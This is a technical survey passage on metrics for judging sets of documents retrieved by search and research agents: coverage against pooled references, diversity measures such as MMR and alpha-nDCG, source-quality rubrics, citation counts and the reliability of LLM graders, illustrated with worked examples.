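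Two language models use a question and its reference answer to write criteria that name specific facts. A third, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, removes duplicates and weak criteria, leaving about 28,000. It also acts as the judge, reading the retrieved set and scoring each criterion from 0 to 4.

Jiang and colleagues tested 12 rerankers and concluded that they can "filter but not compose". The best overall score was 45.9%, for a method called SetR on short factual questions. This score is an average over all nine qualities, and it somewhat overstates coverage. Every method scored above 92% for avoiding conflict on those questions, while none scored above 29% for complementarity.

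An agent that searched Google over several rounds on 200 research questions reached only 22.3% completeness without a reranker and 25.9% with the best one. Another reranker, Rank4Gen, had the highest relevance score but the lowest completeness, 20.3%. It passed on about 12 documents per question, compared with about 21 without a reranker. Adding a document never lowers completeness, so discarding so many probably explains part of the result. The number of documents doesn't fully explain the scores, though, because the reranker with the highest completeness kept only about 20, while SetR kept 29 and scored lower.

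### Who decides what is missing

Every coverage score measures the fraction of a list that a system retrieved, and that list is usually one of several reasonable ones. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that another expert could have cited different papers from those in their expert references and written an equally good section. A low reference coverage may therefore mean that a system missed essential work, or that it retrieved a different but valid set of papers. Comparing two experts' lists for the same paper would give some idea of how high a score to expect.

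DRBench Pro shows that an agent's score can depend heavily on which model helps to build the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 helped to build it and Claude Opus 5 came first, so Huang and colleagues rebuilt the trees, questions and criteria for ten cases with Kimi K2.6, a model from a different company. Claude Opus 5 still came first among the four agents they retested, but its score fell from 56.8% to 40.2% and its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. The ranking of agents held up better than the scores, so it is unwise to read 56.8% as the share of a subject that the agent covered.

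A different bias arises when the list is built from what the tested systems retrieved. For one news collection in *CoverageBench*, people extracted the nuggets from documents that the competing systems had found. A fact that every system missed could not be on the list, so no system lost marks for missing it.

The four invented pipelines show how large the effect can be. Suppose together they find 12 of the 20 highly relevant papers. Broad and Padded both find the same ten, and only Narrow finds the other two. An evaluator who treats these 12 as the complete list would get the following results. The last row is a pipeline added later that finds the remaining eight papers.

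| Pipeline | True recall | Recall against the pooled list |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 10/20 = 0.50 | 10/12 = 0.83 |
| Narrow | 4/20 = 0.20 | 4/12 = 0.33 |
| New pipeline | 8/20 = 0.40 | 0/12 = 0.00 |

The original pipelines look much better than they are, though their ranking relative to each other stays the same. The new pipeline looks useless, even though it found twice as many highly relevant papers as Narrow.

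*FreshStack* is open to a milder form of this bias. Its nuggets come from accepted answers and don't depend on search results, but the labels that link nuggets to documents do. The four search methods that Thakur and colleagues evaluated also supplied the documents that GPT-4o judged, so a new method gets no credit for finding a supporting document outside this pool. Removing questions with an unsupported nugget cut the total by about a third, and some of those questions may have been too hard for the four methods.

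The researchers reduced the problem by searching with the accepted answers and the nuggets as well as the questions, which brought in documents that an ordinary search would have missed. Anyone testing a new pipeline on such a collection can reduce it further by labeling any unjudged documents it retrieves before calculating the score. If the nuggets also came from the pool, the evaluator would need to add any new ones and rescore the older systems against the longer list.

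## Diversity: new material and repeated material

Diversity has at least three meanings in the evaluation of search results. It can mean that a retrieved set includes subjects beyond those in the request, that the resources differ from one another, or that they come from many publishers or several types of source. A set can be diverse in one sense but not in the others. For example, ten papers on ten aspects of wildfires may all come from one journal, and ten newspapers may all print the same agency report.

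### Subjects beyond the request

InnoEval's diversity score measures subjects beyond the request. With T for the idea's topic words and T₁ to Tₙ for those of the resources, as in topic coverage,

diversity = |(T₁ ∪ T₂ ∪ … ∪ Tₙ) − T| / |T₁ ∪ T₂ ∪ … ∪ Tₙ|

The minus sign removes the idea's own words, which leaves the words that the search added. These are the results for the four invented pipelines:

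| Pipeline | Topic words in the set | Also in the request | New | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 28 | 7 | 21 | 0.75 |
| Broad | 14 | 7 | 7 | 0.50 |
| Narrow | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Single | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 |

With this score, a system can get credit for discoveries that topic coverage doesn't count, such as papers on vegetation and slope. Qiao and colleagues found that ScholarEval, a rival system that checks research ideas against the literature, returned highly relevant results that lacked diversity.

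However, the formula gives the same credit to any new word. Padded's 20 off-topic papers add 14 new words, perhaps including "tumour" and "inflation", which raise its score to 0.75, compared with 0.50 for Broad. This is the highest score of the four.

Missed synonyms lower topic coverage but raise this score. If Broad's evacuation papers all used "egress" instead, its diversity would rise from 7/14 to 8/14, because "egress" would count as a new subject. Finding more of what the request asked for can lower the score. If Broad found a paper that added "uncertainty" and no other new word, Broad would cover the whole request, but its diversity would fall to 7/15, or 0.47.

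Repetition doesn't affect diversity, because the union counts each word once. If Broad returned a near-identical copy of every paper, its diversity would still be 0.50.

### Choosing documents that differ

Detecting repetition requires judging a document's value by what the reader has already seen. *Beyond Independent Relevance* (Zhai, Cohen and Lafferty, 2003) applied this idea to subtopic retrieval, which aims to find documents that together cover many parts of a subject.

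Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) is an earlier method with a similar aim. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, build a ranking one document at a time. At each step, they choose the document d with the highest value of

λ × Sim₁(d, q) − (1 − λ) × max Sim₂(d, s)

Here Sim₁ is the document's similarity to the query q, and max Sim₂ is its similarity to the already chosen document s that it most resembles. The setting λ ranges from 0 to 1. At 1, the method produces an ordinary relevance ranking, and at 0, it considers only how much a document differs from those already chosen.

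Suppose that the ranking already has one paper, on a neural network for forecasting wildfires. Three candidates compete for second place:

| Candidate | Similarity to query | Similarity to first paper | Value at λ = 0.9 | Value at λ = 0.7 | Value at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of the first paper | 0.85 | 0.95 | **0.67** | 0.31 | −0.59 |
| Paper on evacuation | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.52 | **0.36** | −0.04 |
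| Paper on medical scans | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.07 | **0.02** |

The near-copy scores highest at 0.9 and the evacuation paper at 0.7. At 0.2 the irrelevant paper scores highest, only because it is unlike the first. Carbonell and Goldstein reduce the risk of choosing an irrelevant paper by considering only documents that pass a relevance threshold.

Carbonell and Goldstein recommend a λ of about 0.3 for exploring a subject, then a rewritten query and a λ of about 0.7 for focusing on its most important parts. In their pilot study, five undergraduates tried MMR and an ordinary ranking without being told how either worked. Four chose MMR for a search task, but the students preferred the ordinary ranking for looking at related documents once they had found a promising area. Five people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the same two steps could suit a research agent that searches over several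 rounds.

MMR selects documents but doesn't score a finished set. An evaluator could score one by averaging the similarity between every pair of documents, but text similarity doesn't always reflect repeated content. Two papers that report opposite results in the same vocabulary may score as near-copies, while a journal article and a news story about the same result may score as quite different.

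### Less credit for each repeated fact

α-nDCG avoids comparing texts by counting nuggets. Clarke, Kolla and colleagues (2008), in *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, define the credit for the document at rank k as

G(k) = Σᵢ J(k, i) × (1 − α)^r(i, k)

The sum runs over all the nuggets. J(k, i) is 1 if the document contains nugget i and 0 if it doesn't, and r(i, k) is the number of higher-ranked documents that contain the same nugget. With α = 0.5, a nugget counts for 1 the first time it appears, 0.5 the second time and 0.25 the third.

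The rest works as in ordinary nDCG: the evaluator divides each document's credit by log₂(1 + k), then divides the total by that of the best possible order. Take five documents that contain nuggets A and B, A, C, B, and D:

| Rank | Nuggets | Credit | Divided by | Discounted credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 2 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 2 | A | 0.5 | 1.585 | 0.315 |
| 3 | C | 1 | 2.000 | 0.500 |
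| 4 | B | 0.5 | 2.322 | 0.215 |
| 5 | D | 1 | 2.585 | 0.387 |

The total is about 3.42. The best order puts the documents with C and D second and third and leaves the repeats until last, which gives about 3.54. The α-nDCG is therefore 3.42 / 3.54, or about 0.97.

The score seems high for a list in which two of the five documents add nothing new, because the list is compared only with other orderings of the same five documents. If the collection also held a document with both C and D, the best possible top five would reach 3.92 and the list's score would fall to 0.87. On the open web, nobody has a complete list of relevant documents, so an evaluator may be tempted to compare a retrieved set only with reorderings of itself. Five copies of one paper would then score a perfect 1, because every order of them is equally good.

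The formula accounts for the chance that labels are wrong. Clarke and colleagues treat α as the probability that a document really contains a nugget when the label says it does. If r earlier documents have that label, the chance that all r labels are wrong, and that the reader therefore still needs the fact, is (1 − α)^r. A repeat keeps some value because the earlier labels may be wrong. For a collection partly labeled by automatic text patterns, the researchers suggested an α of 0.36, because 36% of the patterns' matches were correct in the documents that people had checked. Credit for repeats falls from full at an α of 0 to none at an α of 1.

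One of their examples is a search for "Norwegian Cruise Lines (NCL)" in a newspaper archive, with six questions about the company as the nuggets. The first article answered the question of which company had tried to take NCL over, and the second and third answered only that question again. The only article to name NCL's private island ranked seventh, though the best order would have put it third. α-nDCG was 0.65 for the top three results.

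The penalty for repeats can also change which search technique scores better. Clarke and colleagues tested a common technique in which the search engine adds words from its first results to the query and searches again. This improved ordinary nDCG, but it did not improve the penalized score at α = 0.5. At higher values of α it lowered the score slightly, though the drop was not statistically significant. Research agents that rewrite their queries using what they have just read may run into the same problem.

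### Spread and counts

Another approach is to measure how widely a set spreads through an embedding space, where similar texts lie close together. Park, Baek and colleagues (2025) did this in *Chain of Retrieval* for a system that takes a whole paper as its query. The system searches separately for work related to the paper's motivation, methods and experiments, then uses the best results as new queries. The researchers reduced each retrieved paper's embedding to a point in three dimensions and calculated the volume of the convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. On average, their system's hull was 15% larger than the hull for a search using abstracts and 6.5% larger than the hull for a search using full papers.

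For this comparison, they included only the relevant papers that each method found, using citations to judge relevance. Without such a restriction, one stray paper can greatly increase the hull's volume. The same happens to the hull's area in two dimensions. Four papers at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 have a hull of area 1. A fifth paper two units to the right of the square doubles the area. Adding a hundred papers inside the square, or a copy of every paper, would not change the area.

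Even when the hull includes only relevant papers, a method that finds more of them will tend to have a larger hull, because adding a point can never shrink it. Park and colleagues' system had higher recall than the search using abstracts, by about six percentage points on average, so some of its extra volume probably reflects the number of papers found rather than how different they were. Reducing the embeddings to three dimensions also discards much of what distinguishes the papers.

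Counting distinct documents is cruder but easier to interpret. *SpectraQuery* (Vangara, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reports this count for an assistant that answers questions about batteries from 50 documents split into passages. Over 30 questions, the top three passages came from an average of 1.8 documents and the top five from 2.3, so on average more than half of the top five passages came from a document already in the list.

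This count shows when a pipeline fills its results with pieces of one long article. But it understates the variety if those pieces contain five different findings, and it can overstate the variety because a preprint and its journal version count as two documents. Copies are common on the web. Clarke and colleagues mention an earlier finding that more than 17% of the documents in a TREC collection of US government web pages were essentially duplicates.

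### Websites, owners and types of source

Variety of publishers matters because documents from one organisation may share its mistakes or its interests. Most recent studies of AI search measure it with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. If U websites receive x₁ to x_U citations, and x̄ is the average number, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2U²x̄)

A value of 0 means every site receives the same number of citations, and a value near 1 means a few sites receive nearly all of them.

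Competition regulators use a different measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). It is the sum of the squared percentage shares, and dividing 10,000 by it gives the "effective number" of equally sized sources. The two measures can give very different impressions of a set with 20 citations:

| Citations per site | Gini | HHI | Effective number of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.0 | 2,000 | 5.0 |
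| 16, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 6,500 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 10,000 | 1.0 |

A set that comes entirely from one website has a Gini index of 0, the same as a set spread evenly over five websites. The index compares only the sites that appear, so it needs to be reported with the number of sites. The effective number of sites distinguishes the two sets, since it is 1 for the first and 5 for the second.

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 366,087 citations from 12 models made by OpenAI, Perplexity and Google. The citations led to 83,533 websites, but the news citations were heavily concentrated on a few outlets. OpenAI's models cited Reuters most, Google's cited indiatimes.com and Perplexity's cited the BBC. Pooling the three companies' citations would therefore make news sources look more varied than they are for someone who uses only one company's models.

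Three studies give Gini indices for the same engines. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) covers four consumer markets, including telecommunications and sporting goods. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) checks whether the pages that AI search engines cite are AI-generated. *Ask Again* (2026) repeatedly asks each engine the same questions.

| Engine | Consumer markets | Check for AI-generated pages | Repeated questions |
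|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.684 | 0.648 | 0.806 |
| Gemini | 0.723 | 0.595 | 0.762 |
| Perplexity | 0.671 | 0.563 | 0.583 |

Perplexity has the lowest index in every column, while the order of ChatGPT and Gemini varies. The studies used different questions, so the columns are hard to compare with each other. Even within one study, the ranking can depend on the measure. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Perplexity's Gini index was lower than ChatGPT's, but its 25 most cited sites received a larger share of its citations (31.6% against 29.9%).

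These figures pool citations over many questions, so they don't show how varied the sources are for any one answer. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) counted sources per response. Some of the LLM-based engines cited an average of 4.3 pages from 3.4 sites, compared with 10.3 pages from 7.3 sites for traditional search engines.

On the other hand, *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) concludes that generative search considerably broadens the range of sources consulted. For example, the links in Google's AI Overviews overlapped by less than 50% with the top ten ordinary results. Both findings can be true, since an engine may cite only a few unusual sites per answer. But low overlap is weak evidence of variety, because an engine that always cited the same three obscure sites would have no overlap.

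Counting websites also misses common ownership. Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, matched 9,761 news sites to their owners and measured how web traffic was divided among them in 77 countries. Concentration, measured by the HHI, was typically 1.3 times as high by owner as by outlet. When grouped by owner, citations from AI systems were 1.11 to 1.79 times as concentrated as traffic. Counting owners can also mislead, because their shares of traffic differ. The researchers identified 215 owners in the UK and only 26 in Türkiye, but the effective number of owners was about 5 in the UK and 7 in Türkiye, because the BBC alone had 40% of UK traffic.

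For scientific papers, the number of separate research groups or datasets is often more informative than the number of websites. If all 20 of Broad's papers came from arXiv, the effective number of sites would be 1, even if 20 unrelated research groups had written them.

Retrieved material can also vary by type of source. When Qiao and colleagues limited InnoEval to papers, its judgments became less accurate, especially when it had to compare several ideas. Web pages and code therefore seem to have helped, but a mix of source types doesn't in itself raise the diversity score, since a topic word counts the same whether it comes from a paper or a repository. Counting types wouldn't help much for InnoEval's filtered results either, because the system keeps up to ten of each type, so a full set is always evenly split.

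### When repetition is useful

Samuel and colleagues argue that once a language model has processed one document, others with the same information are redundant. This seems right for settled facts, such as the date of a fire, but it is less convincing for disputed claims.

Suppose three documents report that neural networks forecast wildfires better than physical models do. If they describe tests by three different groups, on fires in California, Greece and Australia, and each test has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But if the second and third documents are only the journal version and the press release of the first, the chance of error is still 20%.

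None of the usual scores reliably separates these two cases. This is what each would do with the second and third documents:

| Measure | Two copies of the first test | Two independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance density | Full credit, unless someone merges duplicates | Full credit |
| Subtopic recall | No credit | No credit |
| InnoEval's diversity | Credit only for new topic words | Credit only for new topic words |
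| MMR | Penalty for similar text | Penalty for similar text |
| α-nDCG (α = 0.5) | 0.5 and 0.25 before the discount for rank | 0.5 and 0.25 before the discount for rank |
| Distinct documents | Two more | Two more |

The table assumes that the claim is a single nugget. MMR could even favour the wrong case, because a press release in everyday language may resemble the original paper less than another group's technical paper does. Carbonell and Goldstein partly allow for this need by advising a higher λ for people who want overlapping documents that reinforce each other. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that repetition may increase a reader's confidence that a fact is correct, and suggest that a future version of their model could include this benefit explicitly.

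Merging duplicate passages before scoring is sensible, but a search engine still loses credit for returning independent confirmation. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used α-nDCG with α = 0.5 on 739 questions, which experts had divided into about four aspects each. The experts merged passages from the same web page that supported the same aspect, so that a search engine wouldn't lose credit for returning two pieces of one page. The remaining repeats come from different pages, and some may be confirmation that a careful reader would want.

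Evaluators could avoid this problem because Clarke and colleagues' definition allows a nugget to be any yes-or-no property of a document. An evaluator could replace the single nugget "neural networks forecast better" with three, one each for tests on Californian, Greek and Australian fires. The three independent tests would then score a discounted total of 2.13, compared with 1.44 for the paper and its two copies. But someone has to know in advance which claims are disputed and what would count as a separate test.

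Different websites can agree without being independent sources. *Synthetic Sources?* found several sites where every cited page that the researchers could retrieve was probably AI-generated, including all 62 from one domain. If such pages rephrase the same original, they could look diverse on measures based on wording or website, even though they add no new evidence.

How much repetition to reward also depends on the purpose of the search. InnoEval grades ideas on both novelty and validity. One earlier paper that did the same thing is enough to show that an idea isn't new, so finding four more doesn't help judge novelty. But five independent tests are much better than one for judging whether the idea works.

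## Quality scores for individual sources

A paper can be exactly on topic and still be a poor source, for example because its authors tested their forecasts on only two fires. InnoEval's fourth score deals with this separately. An LLM grader gives each of the n resources a score, s₁ to sₙ, and the evaluator takes the mean:

quality = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Qiao and colleagues again used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the grader, but their definition gives neither the criteria nor the scale. As with relevance density, the closest guide is the search agent's ranking prompts. All four criteria in the prompt for papers concern relevance. Only the prompts for web pages and code also include criteria for quality, such as whether a page is informative or whether someone else could run the experiments. If the quality scores came from similar prompts, a paper's quality score would measure little more than its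 relevance.

Suppose instead that the grader judges each paper on its own merits, from 0 to 10, without considering the request. Narrow's five papers get 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, for a mean of 7.0. These are the results for all four pipelines:

| Pipeline | Papers | Sum of scores | Quality | Relevance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 1 | 8 | 8.0 | 1.00 |
| Narrow | 5 | 35 | 7.0 | 0.80 |
| Broad | 20 | 120 | 6.0 | 0.50 |
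| Padded | 40 | 240 | 6.0 | 0.25 |

Padded ties with Broad because its 20 off-topic papers come from reputable journals in medicine and economics. If those papers averaged 9, Padded's quality would rise to 7.5, above Narrow's. A quality score that ignores relevance therefore can't detect padding and may even reward it.

One remedy is to average the quality scores of only the highly relevant papers, so that the off-topic ones can't affect the result. Another is to have the grader judge how useful each paper is for the request. If the off-topic papers then got 0, Padded's quality would fall to 3.0, but the score would partly repeat what relevance density measures.

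### Scoring the parts separately

"Quality" covers at least five things: the reliability of the publisher, the strength of the method, recency, whether the source is primary (reporting original work) or secondary, and usefulness for the request. A source may do well on some and badly on others. Here are possible scores for three sources on wildfires:

| Source | Publisher | Method | Recency | Primary | Usefulness | Mean |
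|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest agency's handbook from 2009 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5.0 |
| Newspaper article about a new forecasting test | 8 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 5.0 |
| Preprint that reports the test | 4 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8.0 |

The handbook and the newspaper article have the same mean score, but they aren't equally useful. An agent could still use the handbook for the basic physics of fire, while the article adds almost nothing once the agent has the preprint. A grader who looked mainly at the publisher would rank the preprint last.

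Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, published a full rubric for web pages. It has eight criteria, each scored from 1 to 5:

| Criterion | What earns a 5 |
|---|---|
| Content relevance | A complete answer, with no need to search further |
| Factual accuracy | Claims backed by primary sources |
| Objectivity | Neutral tone and several viewpoints |
| Freshness | An update within roughly the past year |
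| Author accountability | A named author with credentials that a reader can check |
| Ownership | Contact details, leadership and funding all disclosed |
| Domain authority | A government or university site, major news outlet or established brand |
| Layout clarity | No intrusive advertising |

The researchers designed this rubric for people who click on the citations in an AI answer. Pop-ups matter less to an agent that reads extracted text. The rubric also has no criterion for strength of method, so a careful experiment and a careless one could get the same score. An evaluator of wildfire papers would need to add one, such as whether the authors tested their network on fires that were not in its training data.

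Some of the rules are crude. Any .gov or .edu site gets 5 for domain authority, which would include a student's personal page on a university website. A page written in 2012 gets 5 for freshness if its owner updated it in 2025, even just to fix a typo.

Jin and colleagues applied the rubric to 3,996 pages from 12 systems, which answered 100 questions on subjects from shopping to fact-checking. GPT-5 came first overall with 89.1 out of 100, but it was only sixth on content relevance, just behind an ordinary Google search (3.92 against 3.95 out of 5). Its lead came from the other criteria, especially authority and ownership. Gensee, an AI search tool, had the most relevant pages and came third overall. (One of the researchers is also affiliated with the company that makes it.)

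The overall ranking therefore depends on the weights. Content relevance carries about 16% of the weight, and GPT-5 would keep first place until that share reached about half. The comparison also mixes pages cited in the language models' final answers with pages returned by Google and the AI search tools.

The separate scores show which criteria overlap. Ownership, author accountability and domain authority tended to rise and fall together, so an average over all eight criteria partly counts the same thing three times. Freshness had almost no correlation with the other criteria. On the fact-checking questions, the pages scored highest for authority but lowest for freshness, probably because much authoritative material is old. Requiring recent sources for every request would therefore exclude some of the best ones.

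### Citation counts and other measures without a grader

An evaluator can also use existing data instead of asking an LLM. Repository stars and publication dates are easy to collect, and companies sell ratings of whole websites. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026), a study of the health sources that ChatGPT cites, lists Moz's Domain Authority among its tools. This score estimates how well a website is likely to rank in search results, so it reflects prominence more than accuracy. It also gives every paper on a site the same score.

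For papers, the obvious number is the citation count. Patel and colleagues use it in *DeepScholar-Bench* to measure what they call document importance. If S is the set of sources that a system cites and S* is the set that the human experts cited in their own related-work section, then

document importance = min(median citations in S / median citations in S*, 1)

Suppose a system cites five papers, which other papers have cited 3, 8, 12, 40 and 900 times. The median is 12. If the median for the expert's list is 100, document importance is 12/100, or 0.12. Using the median stops a single famous paper from dominating the result, whereas the paper with 900 citations would raise the mean to 193. Because the score is capped at 1, a system gains nothing by citing papers more famous than the expert's.

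Document importance scores were very low. OpenAI DeepResearch scored .124, and no other system in the main comparison scored above .026. The measure also separated systems with similar relevance rates. DeepScholar-ref with o3 had a slightly higher relevance rate than OpenAI DeepResearch but scored only .007 on document importance.

The systems evidently found papers on the right subject but missed the ones that researchers in the field usually cite. The benchmark's restriction to arXiv doesn't explain the low scores, because DeepScholar-ref scored 1.0 on document importance when it had the experts' important arXiv references.

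That may or may not be a fault. Citations take years to accumulate, so a paper published this summer may have four while a standard work from 2017 has 3,000. A system that found the best recent research on wildfire forecasting would score badly against an expert who cited the standard works. Papers on niche subjects also attract fewer citations, though the formula partly allows for this because the expert's list will have a lower median too. The problem remains when a request spans two fields. If it covers neural networks and evacuation, for example, a system could raise its score by citing more papers on neural networks, which generally attract far more citations.

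Dividing a paper's citation count by its age helps a little. A paper with six citations after six months has a rate of 12 a year, twice that of a ten-year-old paper with 60. But the rate for a very new paper depends on a handful of citations, and for a paper published last week it means almost nothing. Comparing each paper with others from the same field and year would be fairer, if the evaluator can decide which field it belongs to.

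A case study in the SciAtlas paper suggests that favoring prominent work might leave out whole branches of a field. Qiao and colleagues had the same agent trace the history of neural network design with and without their graph of papers. Without the graph, the agent concentrated on highly visible milestones. With it, the agent also found branches it had missed, including graph neural networks and state-space models, and more examples within the branches it already had. Adding less-cited papers like these could lower a set's median citation count while making the set a better guide to the field.

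Document importance also does not account for relevance. Ten famous papers on unrelated subjects would score 1.0, for the same reason that Padded does well on quality. A citation is not always an endorsement either, since researchers also cite papers to criticise them.

### LLM ratings against expert ratings

LLM graders can assess new and obscure sources that have no citations, but their ratings need checking against people's. Jin and colleagues compared scores from their grader, Qwen-Plus, with the average of two graduate students' scores for the same 45 pages. The average error ranged from 0.37 points for factual accuracy to 0.91 for freshness, on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper describes the errors as within half a point, but they were larger for three of the eight criteria. The researchers had also used these 45 pages to choose the examples in the grader's prompt, so the errors on new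 pages may well be larger.

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, asking six models to label news outlets as reliable or unreliable from the text of 2,286 homepages. The expert labels came from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists and editors rate news sites from 0 to 100. A site needs 60 points to count as reliable. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* lists NewsGuard's nine criteria, which include correcting errors, avoiding deceptive headlines and disclosing ownership.

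The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets but did worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini labelled 32% of the reliable outlets unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick labelled 35%. One possible reason is that a homepage doesn't show everything NewsGuard considers, such as how a site handles corrections.

Wrongly flagging reliable sources matters more when most sources are reliable. Suppose a retrieved set has 18 reliable sources and two unreliable ones, and the grader catches 90% of the unreliable sources but wrongly flags 32% of the reliable ones. On average, it will flag about eight sources, about six of them reliable. Removing the flagged sources would therefore discard about a third of the reliable ones.

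The models also had trouble with middling outlets. Loru and colleagues compared the models' ratings of 916 of the outlets with those from a second service, Media Bias/Fact Check. The models were often more than 90% accurate on outlets with high or low credibility, but GPT-4o mini labelled 75% of those with medium credibility unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash split them more evenly. The choice of grader made the most difference for sources in the middle, which a score from 0 to 10 is supposed to distinguish between.

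Among outlets that NewsGuard considered reliable, the models also wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than others. The researchers attribute this to associations in the training data, such as misinformation appearing alongside extremist language, rather than to a partisan preference. A pipeline that filtered sources with these models would tend to exclude reliable right-leaning outlets.

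The models also seem to have relied heavily on names. When Gemini had only an outlet's web address, its F1 score was 0.78, and with the homepage it was 0.86. For GPT, the scores were 0.77 and 0.79, so reading the page made almost no difference. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that process both images and text. They associate particular news brands with a level of credibility, which affects their judgments. Someone could exploit this by putting a trusted brand on weak content. The study covers only eight outlets and warns that the ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check are contested and centred on the English-speaking world.

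A publisher's record is good evidence about the publisher, so it belongs in the part of a rubric that scores the publisher. It shouldn't also raise the scores for accuracy and method, because the same reputation would then count several times. An evaluator can test for this by giving the grader the same abstract twice, once under a famous journal's name and once under an unknown one's. If the score for method changes, the grader is judging more than the method.

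A rubric may not stop a grader from rejecting good sources. In a second experiment, Loru and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash choose five criteria, read up to two articles from each outlet and score each criterion separately before reaching a verdict. On 27 Italian outlets, it identified every unreliable one but still had trouble recognizing the reliable ones. Fifty non-experts followed the same steps, and their verdicts showed almost no agreement with NewsGuard's. Ordinary readers may therefore be a poor standard for checking a grader.

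The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones may do better. Most of this evidence is also about whole news outlets, whereas research agents need judgments of single articles and papers. *Public Service Algorithm* (2025) compares model and expert ratings of 30 news articles, but all of the articles come from public service media, so the comparison does little to test whether a model can spot an unreliable source. Graders might defer to famous journals, universities or authors in the same way when they rate scientific papers, but studies of news can't show whether they do.

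### One harmful source in a good set

Even if every grade is accurate, a mean can hide a source that does serious damage. Suppose one of Broad's papers contains invented figures for how long a town takes to evacuate. Cutting its grade from 6 to 0 lowers Broad's quality only from 6.0 to 5.7. In Padded, which returns the same paper among 40, quality falls only to 5.85. Yet the agent might base its main recommendation on that paper.

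The alternatives are to report the lowest grade or the share of sources below a threshold. Here are three possible versions of Broad's 20 grades, all with the same mean:

| Grades | Mean | Minimum | Share below 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 0% |
| One 0, thirteen 6s, six 7s | 6.0 | 0 | 5% |
| Ten 3s, ten 9s | 6.0 | 3 | 50% |

The minimum score exposes the fabricated paper in the second set. But it ranks the third set above the second, even though half of the third set's papers are weak.

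The minimum is also very sensitive to grading errors, especially in large sets. If the grader has a 2% chance of wrongly giving any sound source a very low grade, the chance of at least one such error is 10% for Narrow's five papers, 33% for Broad's 20 and 55% for Padded's 40. A low minimum is best treated as a reason for a person to read the source, since the grade may be wrong.

The share of sources below a threshold is steadier, because one error changes the number below it by only one. For example, an evaluator could report the share of cited news sites that score below NewsGuard's cut-off of 60. However, the share depends on where the threshold is set, as relevance density does, and it doesn't show how bad the failures are. Padding also lowers it. One fabricated paper is 5% of Broad's set but only 2.5% of Padded's, so the evaluator should also report the number of poor sources.

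Averaging the criteria for a single source causes the same problem. Under the weights in *SourceBench*, a page with demonstrably false claims (1 for factual accuracy) but full marks for everything else would score 87.4 out of 100, higher than the average for every system in the study except GPT-5. A safer rubric would give a source credit for freshness, ownership or layout only if it is accurate.

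## How far the LLM grader can be trusted

A language model can grade thousands of papers in the time an expert needs for a few dozen. Some of its labels are wrong, though, and these mistakes carry over into the scores for relevance density, subtopic recall and quality. They matter most to a comparison when they affect some pipelines more than others.

### How a model produces a label

UMBRELA is an open-source grader that reproduces a method Microsoft developed for Bing. Its prompt contains a query, a passage and a scale from 0 to 3, but no worked examples. The model has to consider what the searcher probably wants, how well the passage matches that and how trustworthy the passage is, and then return one whole number.

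*Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) gives the wording of the scale, which follows the one TREC's assessors used in 2023. The paraphrase below illustrates it with invented passages for the query "How many hours ahead can a neural network forecast the spread of a wildfire?"

| Label | Meaning | Example of a passage |
|---|---|---|
| 3, perfectly relevant | Deals only with the query and contains the exact answer | Test results for forecasts 6, 12 and 24 hours ahead |
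| 2, highly relevant | Contains some answer, but unclear or buried in other material | A long description of a network that mentions a 12-hour forecast in passing |
| 1, related | On the subject, but without an answer | An account of how networks spot new fires in satellite images |
| 0, irrelevant | Nothing to do with the query | A study of inflation |

By TREC's convention, labels 2 and 3 count as relevant when a measure needs a yes or a no.

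The scale suits questions that have an answer. A research idea doesn't have one, so an evaluator would have to replace "contains the exact answer" with something like "tests a similar method on the same problem". The new prompt's error rates may differ from the published ones. Rahmani and colleagues mention earlier work in which just paraphrasing a prompt changed how well the model judged.

### Agreement on labels and agreement on rankings

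Studies of LLM graders report two statistics that are easy to confuse. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement on single labels, after allowing for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed share of matching labels and pₑ is the share that would match by chance. Suppose a person and a grader label the same 100 papers. The person marks 30 as relevant and the grader marks 40, including 24 of the person's 30. They agree on those 24 and on the 54 papers that neither marked, so pₒ is 0.78. By chance they would agree on 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54. κ is therefore 0.24 / 0.46, or 0.52. A grader that rejected everything would match the person on 70% of the papers, but its κ would be 0.

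Kendall's tau (τ) measures agreement on the ranking of systems. The evaluator ranks the systems once with human labels and once with the grader's, then checks every pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 0.89 means that the two rankings disagree on about 5.5% of the pairs.

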